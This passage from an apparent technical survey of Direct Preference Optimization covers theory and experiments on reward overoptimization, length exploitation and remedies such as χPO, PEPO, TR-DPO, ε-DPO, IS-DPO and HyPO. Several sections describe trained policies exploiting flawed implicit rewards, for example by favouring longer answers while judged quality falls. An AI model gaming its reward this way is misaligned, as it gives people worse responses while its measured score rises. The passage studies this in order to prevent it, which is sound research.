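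*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) tested χPO on larger models, including some with 7 billion parameters, and found that a competing method, PEPO, consistently did better. The responses in these tests came from a source other than the reference model, so χPO's guarantee didn't apply. The gap narrowed when the responses came from the reference model. This limitation matters in practice because many developers now reuse preference data from other models.

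### Adding a supervised term to DPO

A simpler remedy is to add a supervised term to the DPO loss that raises the probability of the reference's responses. This also began as a form of pessimism, in which the goal was to find the policy that does best under the least favorable reward function that still fits the data. Finding it requires minimizing over rewards inside a maximization over policies, which is hard to do for a language model. Swapping the order of the maximization and minimization turns the problem into DPO plus the supervised term.

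The swap is valid if the set of possible reward functions is convex, meaning that it contains the average of any two of its members. The reward functions that a neural network can represent don't form a convex set. Neither do those in the four-response example, which has only two reward functions, each rewarding a different rare response. Their average would give both rare responses 0.5, and the resulting policy would mostly choose the ordinary response.

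Huang and colleagues show that the supervised term can't prevent the failure in this example. The two candidate policies are mirror images, so they give the reference's responses the same average log-probability. The term therefore can't break the tie at any weight, and training can still select the policy that produces the bad response 93.7% of the time. In a slightly larger example, the method fails at every β. The method's shortfall stays constant when β is small and shrinks no faster than 1/log n when β is large, compared with 1/√n for χPO.

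This is a worst-case result, and the term can still help. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, a similar term kept refusals from becoming less likely. But like the extra term in Jiang and colleagues' loss, it amounts to a forward KL penalty, so it does little to control which unfamiliar text gains probability.

### Preferences without a reward

All these guarantees assume that one reward explains people's preferences. Without that assumption, a natural goal is the minimax winner, the policy with the best worst-case win rate against any other policy. Huang and colleagues prove that covering this policy is not enough to learn it. They construct two problems in which the reference produces a minimax winner's responses at least half as often as the winner does, but every algorithm still falls short by a fixed amount on at least one of the two, however many comparisons it has. To establish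 that a policy can't be beaten, an algorithm also needs data on the policies that might beat it.

An iterative version of χPO works under the stronger condition that, for any policy, the data cover some response strategy that does nearly as well against it as any other. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) obtains a guarantee for games with a KL penalty without using pessimism. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result because the guarantee assumes that the data cover the equilibrium policy paired with every opponent.

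### KL with explicit pessimism

If KL's weakness is that it ignores uncertainty about the reward, one could keep KL and subtract a penalty for that uncertainty from the estimated reward. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) do this in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*. They fit a reward function, lower each response's score by a margin that reflects how poorly the data determine it, and apply the tilting formula to the lowered scores. In the four-response example, this method would lower the scores of both rare responses because neither appears in the data. If it scored them at 0 and the others correctly, the KL-optimal policy at β = 0.1 would give the ordinary response 99% of the time.

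Zhao and colleagues prove a single-policy guarantee for this method. A tilted policy's shortfall is at most the average squared error of its scores divided by β, but the average is taken under an unknown policy between the learned one and the optimal one. If the scores never exceed the true rewards, that average is largest under the optimal policy, so the data need to cover only that policy. Reaching a shortfall of ε then takes a number of samples proportional to 1/ε, instead of the usual 1/ε².

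That fast rate applies to the KL-penalized objective, not to true reward alone. The penalized objective is flat near its optimum, so small errors in the policy reduce it only slightly. When chi-squared regularization is also measured by its own penalized objective, it needs neither pessimism nor any coverage condition, because the penalty keeps both the optimal and the learned policy close to the reference. Under KL, coverage can be a demanding requirement, since the optimal policy can multiply a response's reference probability by up to exp(R/β).

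*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for problems with a short list of responses, pessimism gives a shortfall proportional to C/(βn) when the penalty is strong and √(C/n) when it is weak, where C is the largest ratio between the optimal policy's probabilities and the reference's. No algorithm can do substantially better. The √(C/n) rate has the same form as χPO's. Earlier work cited in the paper reached a 1/n rate without pessimism, but with an extra factor of exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

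*Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) finds the same pattern in multi-step problems. Pessimism isn't necessary for the fast rate, but it removes an explicit exponential dependence on the strength of regularization and the number of steps. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) shows that pessimism also gives a fast rate under forward KL with single-policy coverage. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) leaves open whether pessimism is needed at high temperatures, where the KL penalty is strong.

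In theory, KL with explicit pessimism can give the same kind of coverage guarantee as χPO, but the uncertainty is difficult to measure. Ji and colleagues' algorithm counts how often each response appears in the data, which is unworkable for text because almost every response appears at most once. Zhao and colleagues tested their method on simulated bandits and images of handwritten digits, not on language models. Their method also subtracts the margin from an explicit reward function, which DPO was designed to do without.

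## Measured overoptimization in direct methods

In RLHF, researchers can watch the reward model's score rise while true quality falls, but a direct method has no separate score to plot. In an online discussion of the DPO paper, a commenter conjectured early on that the policy would still exploit a flawed reward, but that the reward would be implicit rather than explicit. The commenter suggested testing this with an experiment like Gao and colleagues'.

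Researchers now usually plot judged quality against KL divergence from the reference, and call it overoptimization when quality falls as the divergence grows. This is closer to the RLHF definition than it looks, because a policy's average implicit reward equals β times its KL divergence. With β fixed, the average implicit reward therefore rises with the divergence even as quality falls.

### The 2024 experiments

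*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* covers three direct methods, three sizes of Pythia model (1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters) and seven values of β, for 63 combinations in total. The methods are DPO, IPO and a version of SLiC that uses log-ratios to the reference. This version of SLiC has the hinge loss max(0, 1 − β·gap), where the gap is again the preferred response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's. At β = 0.1, SLiC's gradient is zero once the gap reaches 10 nats, IPO's gradient reduces the gap if it exceeds 10, and DPO's gradient always increases the gap but shrinks as the gap grows.

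The researchers trained each policy for one pass through 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. They then sampled summaries of 256 held-out posts from each policy and used GPT-4 to compare them with the summaries in the dataset. They also tested several checkpoints from partway through each pass.

With all three methods, the win rate rose with KL divergence, peaked and then fell. When β was small, most policies were at their best after about a quarter of the pass. That is roughly 180 training steps, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150 of them, so the decline began soon after training reached full speed. (There were only a few checkpoints per run, so the true peaks may have come a little earlier or later.)

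Larger models degraded less. At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from the reference than the larger ones, performed worse and began to decline almost immediately. In Gao and colleagues' RLHF experiments, the size of the reward model had a large effect and the size of the policy had little. In a direct method, one network is both policy and reward model, so it makes sense that its size matters.

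IPO reached lower KL divergences than DPO and SLiC at the same β, and the largest IPO model showed little or no decline. Some of this is because β is scaled differently in the losses. As the paper defines them, DPO's best gap for a pair is always at least twice IPO's at the same β. A method that stays below the KL divergences where performance declines will look robust, whether or not it would do better than the others at those divergences.

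Gao and colleagues' curve fitted the win rates with half the typical error of a quadratic in KL. However, a quadratic in √KL fitted about as well as their curve, so the data support a hump in win rate as a function of √KL, but not their specific formula.

### Length exploitation

Preference data often favor longer responses, and DPO tends to exaggerate this. To measure the effect, the researchers sampled responses to held-out prompts and calculated how much of the variation in their log-ratios was explained by length alone. Length explained far more for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the two larger models, and it also explained more when the policy had stayed close to the reference. The researchers hypothesize that a model with limited capacity, or one kept close to the reference, relies on the simplest feature that predicts the labels.

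Length doesn't seem to be the main cause of the decline. Its share of the variation was highest at small KL divergences, but quality fell at large ones. The absolute effect of length could still have grown while its share shrank. As a more direct test, the researchers added a length correction to DPO on the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The correction changed the relationship between KL divergence and win rate, but quality still declined, and the researchers thought the correction might even have made the decline worse.

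### Accuracy is a poor guide to quality

People usually judge a reward model by how often it ranks the preferred response above the rejected one, and they can score a policy's implicit reward the same way. For DPO and SLiC, this accuracy had little or no relationship to the quality of the policy's responses. IPO showed a weak relationship, but only because larger models were better at both, and it disappeared among models of the same size. The training loss was no better at predicting quality.

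This fits the earlier point that the comparisons barely constrain responses outside the data, which the policy may well produce.

### How strong is the evidence?

The hump recurred across methods and model sizes, and a smaller set of runs with DPO and SLiC, using Gemma 2 2B and Anthropic's dialogue data, showed the same trend. But these experiments have some weaknesses:

- β doesn't set a target for KL divergence. The researchers chose β and measured the divergence afterwards, so policies with a high divergence also differed in β and in how long they had trained. The curves therefore don't show that divergence itself does the damage.

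- The judge was a language model, while the preference labels came from people. A policy could lose points for satisfying the labelers in ways GPT-4 dislikes. With 256 posts, the margin of error on one win rate is also about 6 percentage points.

- The models were small, and Pythia was already old in 2024. The researchers said that they lacked the compute to go larger.

In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B on the same kind of summaries, but used a single "gold" reward model both to label the comparisons and to judge the results. When β was 0.01, DPO and most of its variants peaked after training on 30–40% of the data and then got worse as KL divergence rose. Disagreement between the judge and the labelers can't explain this decline, although the gold model could misjudge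 unusual text.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* provides the best evidence for larger models. The researchers trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one with 34 billion on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses from many language models. DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for the first few epochs (passes through the data) and then dropped substantially. The peak probably came later than in the Pythia experiments partly because the researchers trained only adapters, small sets of added weights with about 1% as many parameters as the model.

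The loss on held-out comparisons did not show when to stop training. The checkpoint with the lowest loss did not have the best win rate, and higher losses often went with better responses.

So the decline under prolonged training also occurs in models other than Pythia. The relationship with KL divergence is less well established for larger models, because the 2026 experiments plotted quality against epochs rather than KL divergence. A single pass may also end before quality declines. In one experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, described below, quality was still increasing along with KL divergence during the pass.

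### What would count as a repair

The quality–KL frontier is the best quality that a method achieves at each KL divergence from the reference policy. A fix for overoptimization can raise the frontier, so that the policy is better at the same divergence. Or it can leave the frontier unchanged and slow the policy's movement away from the reference, so that training is more likely to end near peak quality. Slower movement is useful, but stopping training at the right time would do the same. Gao and colleagues found that the explicit KL penalty in RLHF slowed this movement without raising the frontier.

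A policy can score higher on a benchmark simply because its training stopped at a better KL divergence from the reference policy, so benchmark scores alone can't show which method is better. Methods need to be compared at equal KL divergence.

### Moving the reference

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, update the reference policy during training. Their method, TR-DPO, has two versions. The soft version replaces the reference's parameters at every step with a weighted average of the policy's and the reference's. The hard version copies the policy into the reference at a fixed interval, such as every 512 steps.

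Gorbatovski and colleagues base their argument on the curvature of the DPO loss, which for one pair is σ(margin)·σ(−margin). It falls from 0.25 at a margin of 0 to 0.007 at a margin of 5. They suspect that if the preferred responses have started losing probability by the time the margin is this large, the flat loss makes it hard for training to reverse the trend. Copying the policy into the reference resets every margin to zero and restores the curvature.

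Resetting the reference model also undoes the slowdown in DPO's updates as margins grow. After a reset, the updates return to their initial strength, starting from the current policy. As expected, the policy ends up further from the original model. Gorbatovski and colleagues accept this, arguing that distance isn't harmful if quality improves.

In the tree problem from the 2024 study, both versions of TR-DPO raised the probability of the preferred path on average over 100 runs, whereas DPO again moved probability to paths outside the data. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model, hard updates raised the score on AlpacaEval 2 from 18.2% to 27.7%. (AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers with a baseline's, and this score corrects for answer length.) The improvement was less consistent on summaries, where both versions lost slightly more head-to-head comparisons with DPO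 than they won at 12 billion parameters.

Gorbatovski and colleagues claim that TR-DPO achieves a better tradeoff between response quality and KL divergence than DPO. Using Pythia 2.8B at several values of β, they plotted GPT-4's ratings of coherence, helpfulness and similar qualities against KL divergence from the original model. The two methods' ratings were about equal at low divergence. At higher divergence, DPO's ratings fell, while TR-DPO's were better and reached a higher peak. This evidence is only suggestive because the ratings came from just 150 prompts, all of them provocative.

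### A separate β for each comparison

In *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) keep the reference policy fixed and adjust β instead. Their method, ε-DPO, tests for each comparison whether a slightly different β would separate the two responses better.

Training a second model to find out would be expensive, but the tilting formula provides a shortcut. If the current policy is optimal for β, the optimal policy for the smaller coefficient β/(1 + ε) is proportional to π^(1+ε)·π_ref^(−ε). One can approximate it token by token from these logits:

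(1 + ε)·(policy's logits) − ε·(reference's logits)

Replacing ε with −ε gives the policy for the larger coefficient β/(1 − ε). DPO already computes both sets of logits, so this requires no extra passes through either model.

ε-DPO uses a smaller β for a pair if that would increase the odds of the preferred response and a larger β would reduce them. It uses the larger β if the reverse is true, and otherwise leaves β unchanged. The average β over the batch becomes the starting β for the next step.

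When each response is a single token, the log-odds under the smaller β are the current log-odds plus ε·gap, so ε-DPO lowers β if the gap is positive and raises it if the gap is negative. Pairs that the policy has moved in the wrong direction get a larger β and usually a stronger gradient. Per-token normalization complicates this for longer responses, but Lee and colleagues still found that the pairs for which the rule would raise β had smaller margins on average.

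The table shows results for Llama-3-Instruct with 8 billion parameters. It includes β-DPO, an earlier method that adjusts β for a whole batch at a time, and Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.3% | 37.9% | 32.6% |
| β-DPO | 43.4% | 38.2% | not reported |
| TR-DPO, soft | 43.5% | 46.8% | 34.7% |
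| TR-DPO, hard | 42.8% | 47.2% | 32.4% |
| ε-DPO | 46.4% | 44.9% | 36.7% |

TR-DPO has the highest raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2 but scores below ε-DPO after the correction for length, so longer answers probably account for some of its raw advantage. β-DPO follows roughly the opposite rule to ε-DPO, giving a larger β to pairs with larger margins, and it still beats DPO. The benchmark gains therefore don't show that either rule works for its stated reason. The scores for the other methods come from earlier papers, which is another reason to be cautious about small differences.

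Lee and colleagues measured the frontier with Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's dialogue data, using four values of β and a small preference model called PairRM as judge. The best ε-DPO policy outperformed the best DPO policy. TR-DPO moved further from the reference than either of the other methods and performed worse than ε-DPO at the same divergence.

This doesn't quite contradict Gorbatovski and colleagues, who compared TR-DPO with ordinary DPO, because TR-DPO could outperform DPO and still do worse than ε-DPO. But it does suggest that TR-DPO often uses more KL divergence than necessary. A few points on one small model give some evidence that ε-DPO shifts the frontier. In an experiment with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, larger values of ε made both KL divergence and quality grow faster during training, so the method doesn't generally keep the policy close to the reference model.

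### Importance sampling

Nguyen and colleagues start from the fact that offline training uses the reference's responses, not the policy's. When the gap is small, the DPO loss for a pair is approximately

0.69 − β·gap/2 + β²·gap²/8

The middle term rewards separating the two responses, and the last term limits that separation. If both responses come from the current policy, the gradient of gap² is on average proportional to the gradient of KL(π‖π_ref), so the last term acts as a KL penalty. With offline responses, this is true only while the policy remains close to the reference. In an example with four possible responses, the two gradients pointed in nearly the same direction when β was large, but their similarity dropped quickly as β fell and could become negative.

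Importance sampling corrects for data that come from the wrong distribution by weighting each example according to how likely it is under the right one. The method, IS-DPO, multiplies the loss for each comparison by

[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] · [π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]

and caps the weight so that a few comparisons can't dominate. If the policy has become less likely to write the two responses, they count for less.

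In the earlier example of likelihood displacement, the preferred response lost 5 nats and the rejected one lost 21. The weight for that pair is e^(−26), or about 5 in a trillion, so IS-DPO has effectively stopped training on it, while DPO would keep widening the gap. As more pairs lose probability, more of the dataset drops out, and IS-DPO training gradually stops without anyone choosing a stopping point.

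In the summarization experiments with β = 0.01, IS-DPO settled at a √KL of about 5.5 (a KL of about 30 nats) and did not decline as DPO did. On Anthropic's dialogue data, it beat the dataset's preferred responses 74.0% of the time according to GPT-4, compared with 71.1% for DPO.

Most of the benefit at small β seems to come from slower training, and Nguyen and colleagues compare the effect to early stopping. There is also some sign of a better frontier, because at β = 0.1 IS-DPO moved further from the reference than the other methods and still achieved a higher win rate, which slower training alone wouldn't produce. However, the weights apply only to responses in the dataset. They can stop training from moving more probability to responses outside it, but they can't identify a bad response that nobody compared or recover probability that has already moved to it.

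### Penalizing uncertainty

A more cautious policy would avoid responses whose rewards are uncertain. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (Houliston, Pace and colleagues, 2024) estimates this uncertainty with five small reward models, each trained on a different 90% of the data. If the models' estimates for a response differ by u, the method discounts the response's reward by a factor of exp(−u/τ), where τ is a temperature that controls the strength of the discount.

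Putting the discounted reward through the DPO derivation multiplies each implicit reward in the loss by exp(u/τ). This is intended to make an uncertain preferred response's reward appear large enough already, so that training pushes the response up less. But if the preferred response's log-ratio is negative, as it often is during DPO training, the factor makes the margin smaller and the pair's weight larger. The partition function also stops canceling when the two responses have different uncertainties, and the loss leaves it out.

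The method improved on DPO in a small test with GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters). Its average reward on 500 dialogue prompts was 0.099, compared with −0.001 for DPO and 0.306 for the dataset's preferred responses. The same reward models supplied the uncertainties and scored the responses, and they ranked only 67% of held-out pairs correctly. Both policies used the same β, so the comparison doesn't show whether the frontier moved. The method also needs separate reward models, so its reward isn't entirely implicit.

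*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* proposes PEPO, which estimates uncertainty from several DPO policies. PEPO splits the comparisons into two or more parts and trains a separate adapter on each, using a slightly modified DPO loss. For each response, it takes the lowest probability that any of the policies gives, after correcting for each policy's overall level, and then renormalizes. This is the same as applying the tilting formula to the lowest of the implicit rewards.

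Suppose three policies give an ordinary response probabilities of 40%, 45% and 50%, and a piece of gibberish 30%, 0.1% and 0.01%. If we ignore the level correction, the minimums are 40% and 0.01%, so the gibberish is left with almost no probability. The method relies on the policies making different mistakes, so if they all learn to favor long answers, the minimum will too.

PEPO's win rates rose and then leveled off in the experiments where DPO's fell. With Llama 8B, its best win rate against the starting model was 76.1%, compared with 69.7% for DPO with a supervised term. Using too many policies made the results worse because each one had less data. These comparisons also plot quality against epochs, so they show that PEPO's win rate peaked higher and held up longer, but not how far the policy had moved to reach that peak. A practical drawback is that PEPO has to run all its policies to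 generate each response, and it doesn't produce a single model that developers could train further.

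## What an explicit reward model and fresh samples add

DPO omits RLHF's reward model, which can score responses nobody has compared, and its KL term, which is measured on the current policy's own responses. Developers can restore either one without the other. In online DPO, the policy keeps generating new pairs of responses, and a reward model or another judge picks the better response in each pair. Hybrid preference optimization (HyPO) keeps DPO's fixed comparisons and adds a KL penalty on unlabeled samples from the policy.

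| Method | Scores new responses | Separate KL term on the policy's own samples |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Yes | Yes |
| Online DPO | Yes | No |
| HyPO | No | Yes |
| DPO | No | No |

### What the data have to cover

Song and colleagues explain the difference between RLHF and direct methods in terms of coverage. Global coverage requires that no policy the network could represent makes any response more than C times as probable as the reference does. If a policy can be any distribution, C must be at least the number of possible responses, which is about 10^470 for responses of 100 tokens. Local coverage applies the same limit only to policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference.

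Suppose that a learned reward has a mean squared error of ε on the reference's responses. Song and colleagues prove that the resulting policy falls short of the best KL-penalized score by at most a constant times

- C_global·√ε for DPO
- C_local·√ε for RLHF

The factor C appears because the relevant error is on the trained policy's responses, which may be rare under the reference. RLHF gets the smaller factor because it clips the reward to a range R, whereas DPO's implicit reward has no such limit. Clipping keeps the policy within R/β nats of the reference, so the data only need to cover policies in that region.

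Their counterexample has three responses, one of which has zero probability under the reference policy. Suppose the reference gives each of the other two 50% and people like them equally, so the best policy is the reference itself. With β = 0.1, a policy whose implicit rewards for both are too low by 0.01 gives each of them 45.2%, which leaves 9.5% for the third response. The error doesn't change any of the predicted preferences in the data, but the KL divergence is infinite and the penalized score is minus infinity.

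The infinity is somewhat artificial, because language models never give a response exactly zero probability. If the reference gave the third response a probability of one in a trillion, the divergence would be 2.3 nats and the penalty only 0.23. The practical danger is that the third response could be terrible and DPO would have no way to detect it.

RLHF's guarantee can also be weak. When the policy's KL divergence from the reference is 10 nats, a response the policy gives half the time can be up to e^20, or about 485 million, times as probable under the policy as under the reference. Local coverage assumes such extreme ratios don't occur. Song and colleagues suspect that RLHF with a KL penalty can't achieve χPO's single-policy guarantee.

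### Restoring only the KL term

HyPO follows directly from this analysis. At each step, it computes the DPO loss on a batch of comparisons. It then samples responses to some prompts from the policy and uses them to estimate a KL penalty. The method has to generate text, but it doesn't need a reward model or value network.

Song and colleagues tested HyPO on Reddit summaries with Pythia models, training for one pass through the data and using GPT-4 as the judge.

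| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO's summaries were better than DPO's, and its policies stayed closer to the reference. But DPO's performance may already have peaked at a lower divergence, so stopping its training earlier might have brought some of the same benefit.

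An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and to 30.7% with HyPO. On MT-Bench, DPO lowered the model's score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

HyPO still did worse than PPO on the summaries, so the missing KL term is probably not DPO's only problem. Song and colleagues suggest that a learned reward function may also generalize better.

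### Online and offline training at equal KL

The cleanest evidence for fresh samples comes from *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), which compared online and offline training at equal KL divergence. Both used the IPO loss, so they differed only in their data. An 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model stood in for human labelers and relabeled four existing datasets. Offline policies trained directly on these comparisons. For online training, a 770-million-parameter proxy preference model learned from the same comparisons, then labeled pairs of the current policy's responses. The policies also had 770 million parameters.

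With both online and offline training, quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference. Online policies were generally better at the same divergence, and their peak quality was higher on all four datasets. The difference was largest for summarization and helpful dialogue. Tang and colleagues tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training, so tuning can't explain the online advantage.

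To find out why, Tang and colleagues saved every labeled pair that an online run had generated and trained new policies on the same pairs in random order. Training in the original order would have reproduced the online run exactly. The new policies did little better than ordinary offline ones, except on a dataset from Chatbot Arena. Shuffling the pairs only slightly did not hurt performance.

Coverage alone doesn't easily explain this, because the shuffled data contained exactly the same responses. Timing seems to matter too. One reason may be that the squared gap, in Nguyen and colleagues' analysis, acts as a KL penalty only when the responses come from the current policy. In shuffled data, most pairs come from an earlier or later version of the policy.

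Training on better responses didn't close the gap between online and offline training either. When both responses in every pair came from a strong policy that had finished online training, offline policies improved only slightly on their starting point. Offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model. The gap narrowed slowly as policies grew to 11 billion parameters.

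### Comparisons with PPO

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO with full RLHF. It also tests iterative DPO, which repeatedly generates responses, labels them and trains on the new pairs. The safety results below are for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and the programming results are for Code Llama with 34 billion.

| Measure | Before preference training | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
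|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Helpfulness compared with a published model | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| Introductory programming problems solved | 38.6% | not reported | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| Competition programming problems solved | 15.2% | 0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

DPO scored 55.4% on safety when the reference was a general instruction-following model. Fine-tuning the reference on safe responses from the preference dataset raised the score to 71.8%, and removing pairs in which both responses were safe or both were unsafe accounted for most of the further rise to 95.8%. PPO reached 99.5% without either step. On the competition problems, the DPO model ended up writing meaningless snippets of code.

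These comparisons provide limited evidence about learned reward models. In the programming tasks, PPO's reward came from running the policy's programs on test cases, which gave it new and nearly perfect information throughout training. DPO's pairs for the competition problems came from correct and incorrect programs already in the dataset. However, iterative DPO did get test results on sampled programs, and it still made the model worse.

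PPO also needed careful tuning. Xu and colleagues' initial version solved only 18.0% of the introductory problems, less than half as many as the model it started from. They improved it most by using larger batches, and they also normalized the advantages and slowly moved the reference model toward the policy. They didn't compare the methods at equal KL divergence.

### Where the advantage could come from

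In most of these experiments, the reward model was trained on the same human comparisons as DPO, so it's odd that using one helps. Swamy and colleagues point out that a reward model can't contain more information about human preferences than its training data, and that sampling from the policy can't add any. They also prove that, under the assumptions described earlier, RLHF and DPO produce the same policy.

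Swamy and colleagues designed an experiment to match those assumptions as closely as possible. They trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO as the optimizer for both online and offline training. They trained the reward model from the same checkpoint as the policy and on the same comparisons. For online training, they generated 25 summaries of each post with the policy and paired the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest.

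Online training still had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the difference stayed about the same with smaller portions of the data. A round of online training also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO, without any new human labels.

Further experiments tested several explanations for why online training helped. Nearly tripling the number of prompts in online training barely changed the results, which suggests that extra samples don't merely make optimization easier. Online training also helped when all the comparisons came from a single model, so the benefit didn't seem to depend on reward models being able to use more varied data than policies can. Better regularization didn't seem to be the whole answer either, since both online and offline training used the same DPO loss.

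The remaining explanation is that judging a response is often simpler than writing one. Checking that a route through a maze reaches the exit without crossing a wall, for example, is simpler than working out which way to turn at every junction. If networks learn simple functions from less data, a reward model can approximate people's preferences with fewer comparisons than a policy can. Reinforcement learning then has to search only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while DPO searches all policies.

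DPO's implicit reward has the same difficulty. In the token-level reading of DPO, a policy's logits are Q-values, so they have to account for everything that might follow each token. The formula linking rewards and policies works in both directions, but finding the optimal policy for a given reward is a hard search problem.

Swamy and colleagues tested this by making summaries about as easy to write as to judge. When the summaries were two words long, online training improved the win rate by about 1 percentage point at most. It didn't help when the reward measured word overlap with a particular human-written summary. A model has to know the human summary to judge by that standard, and then it could write that summary itself.

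The hypothesis could have failed these tests, so passing them is evidence for it. But a dataset can cover two-word summaries much more thoroughly than long ones, so a coverage explanation would predict the first result too.

Shi and colleagues give a mathematical example of a simple reward that is harder to learn through a policy. The true reward depends on only k of d possible features, and the training data contains n comparisons. A reward model trained to find sparse solutions can reach an error proportional to k·log(d)/n. DPO's error is at least proportional to d/n, because the reward's sparsity is lost when it is rewritten in terms of the policy. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, k·log(d)/n is about 14 times smaller than d/n, ignoring constants. Ordinary reward models aren't explicitly trained to find sparse solutions, so the advantage in practice depends on whether training favors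 simple functions anyway.

### How well implicit rewards generalize

Rafailov and colleagues left open how well DPO would generalize to unfamiliar text compared with an explicit reward. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, each on one of three preference datasets, and measured how often DPO's implicit reward and an explicit reward ranked the preferred response higher.

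On new examples from the same dataset, the two did about equally well, with the explicit reward ahead in 52% of the experiments. On other datasets, it was ahead in more than 90%. The differences in accuracy averaged 3% and were at most 7%.

Lin and colleagues found that an explicit reward model helped more than DPO's implicit reward when they used each for further training. Offline DPO raised a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model's score on AlpacaEval from 5.9% to 10.1%. Two more rounds of training on fresh responses raised it to 13.9% when they chose the pairs with an explicit reward model, but only to 11.1% when they used the DPO model's implicit reward.

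*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that a language model can recognize correct responses through its implicit reward without being able to write them, so the difficulty of writing them need not make implicit rewards less accurate. The experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start, because they are easy to check but hard to find. A Pythia model trained through its implicit reward never wrote a correct route, but it told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, slightly better than an explicit reward model's 98.0%.

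They also prove more generally that an implicit reward can rank correct answers above incorrect ones even when its policy rarely answers correctly. At β = 0.1, an implicit reward can score every correct answer at least 1 higher than every incorrect one while the probability of answering correctly rises by a factor of at most e^10, or about 22,000. If the reference policy is right once in a trillion attempts, the trained policy will still almost never be right.

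This weakens one explanation for the lower accuracy of implicit rewards, but it doesn't favor DPO, because the model ranked routes almost perfectly yet was very poor at producing them. The experiment also doesn't settle how much data learning takes, which is part of Swamy and colleagues' hypothesis.

Razin and colleagues instead point to how each reward is computed. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, which tends to be similar for responses with similar meanings. An implicit reward adds up the log-probabilities of specific tokens, so raising it for one response may leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged or even lower it.

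The comparison covered six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Explicit rewards usually did better than implicit ones on paraphrases or translations of responses like those in the training data. When the subject changed to mathematics or code, implicit rewards did as well or better. The advantage of explicit rewards therefore depends on what kind of unfamiliar text the policy produces.

### When the network can't express the best policy

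Gopalan and colleagues show how DPO can go wrong when the network can't represent every policy, even with unlimited data and perfect coverage. Their example has three responses with the same rewards as A, B and C in the earlier examples (1, 0 and 2), and a reference policy that gives each a probability of one third. The trained policy has one parameter θ, and its probabilities for A, B and C are proportional to e^θ, 1 and e^(−θ), so raising A relative to B lowers C.

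Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between A and B. DPO raises θ to fit people's preference for A, which makes C, the best response, less likely. RLHF with an accurate reward model instead lowers θ and makes C more likely. The table gives both optima for β = 1.

| Response | Reward | Reference | DPO | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 33.3% | 66.5% | 9.1% |
| B | 0 | 33.3% | 24.5% | 24.5% |
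| C | 2 | 33.3% | 9.0% | 66.4% |
| Average reward | | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.42 |

DPO makes the policy worse than the reference. If most of the comparisons were between A and C, DPO would move the policy in the right direction, so the result depends on which pairs people compared. No response is more than three times as probable under any policy as under the reference, so global coverage holds. The failure is consistent with Song and colleagues' theorem, because the theorem also requires an accurate implicit reward, which this policy can't represent.

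AuxDPO, the remedy from Gopalan and colleagues, adds an adjustable offset to each response's implicit reward during training. A penalty keeps the offsets from changing the direction in which RLHF would move the policy. The offsets can then account for the part of people's preferences that the policy can't express, which no longer distorts θ. Gopalan and colleagues justify the method only for large β, where the policy stays close to the reference.

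The experimental results are nevertheless encouraging. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on general preference data improved its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions from many subjects. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. AuxDPO uses neither a reward model nor fresh samples, so at least some of DPO's problems can be solved offline.

Fresh samples alone may not help when the policy network can't represent the optimal policy. Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO can then be no better than offline DPO and strictly worse than RLHF. But if the reward model and the policy are limited in the same way, online DPO can outperform both offline DPO and RLHF.

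### Reward distillation

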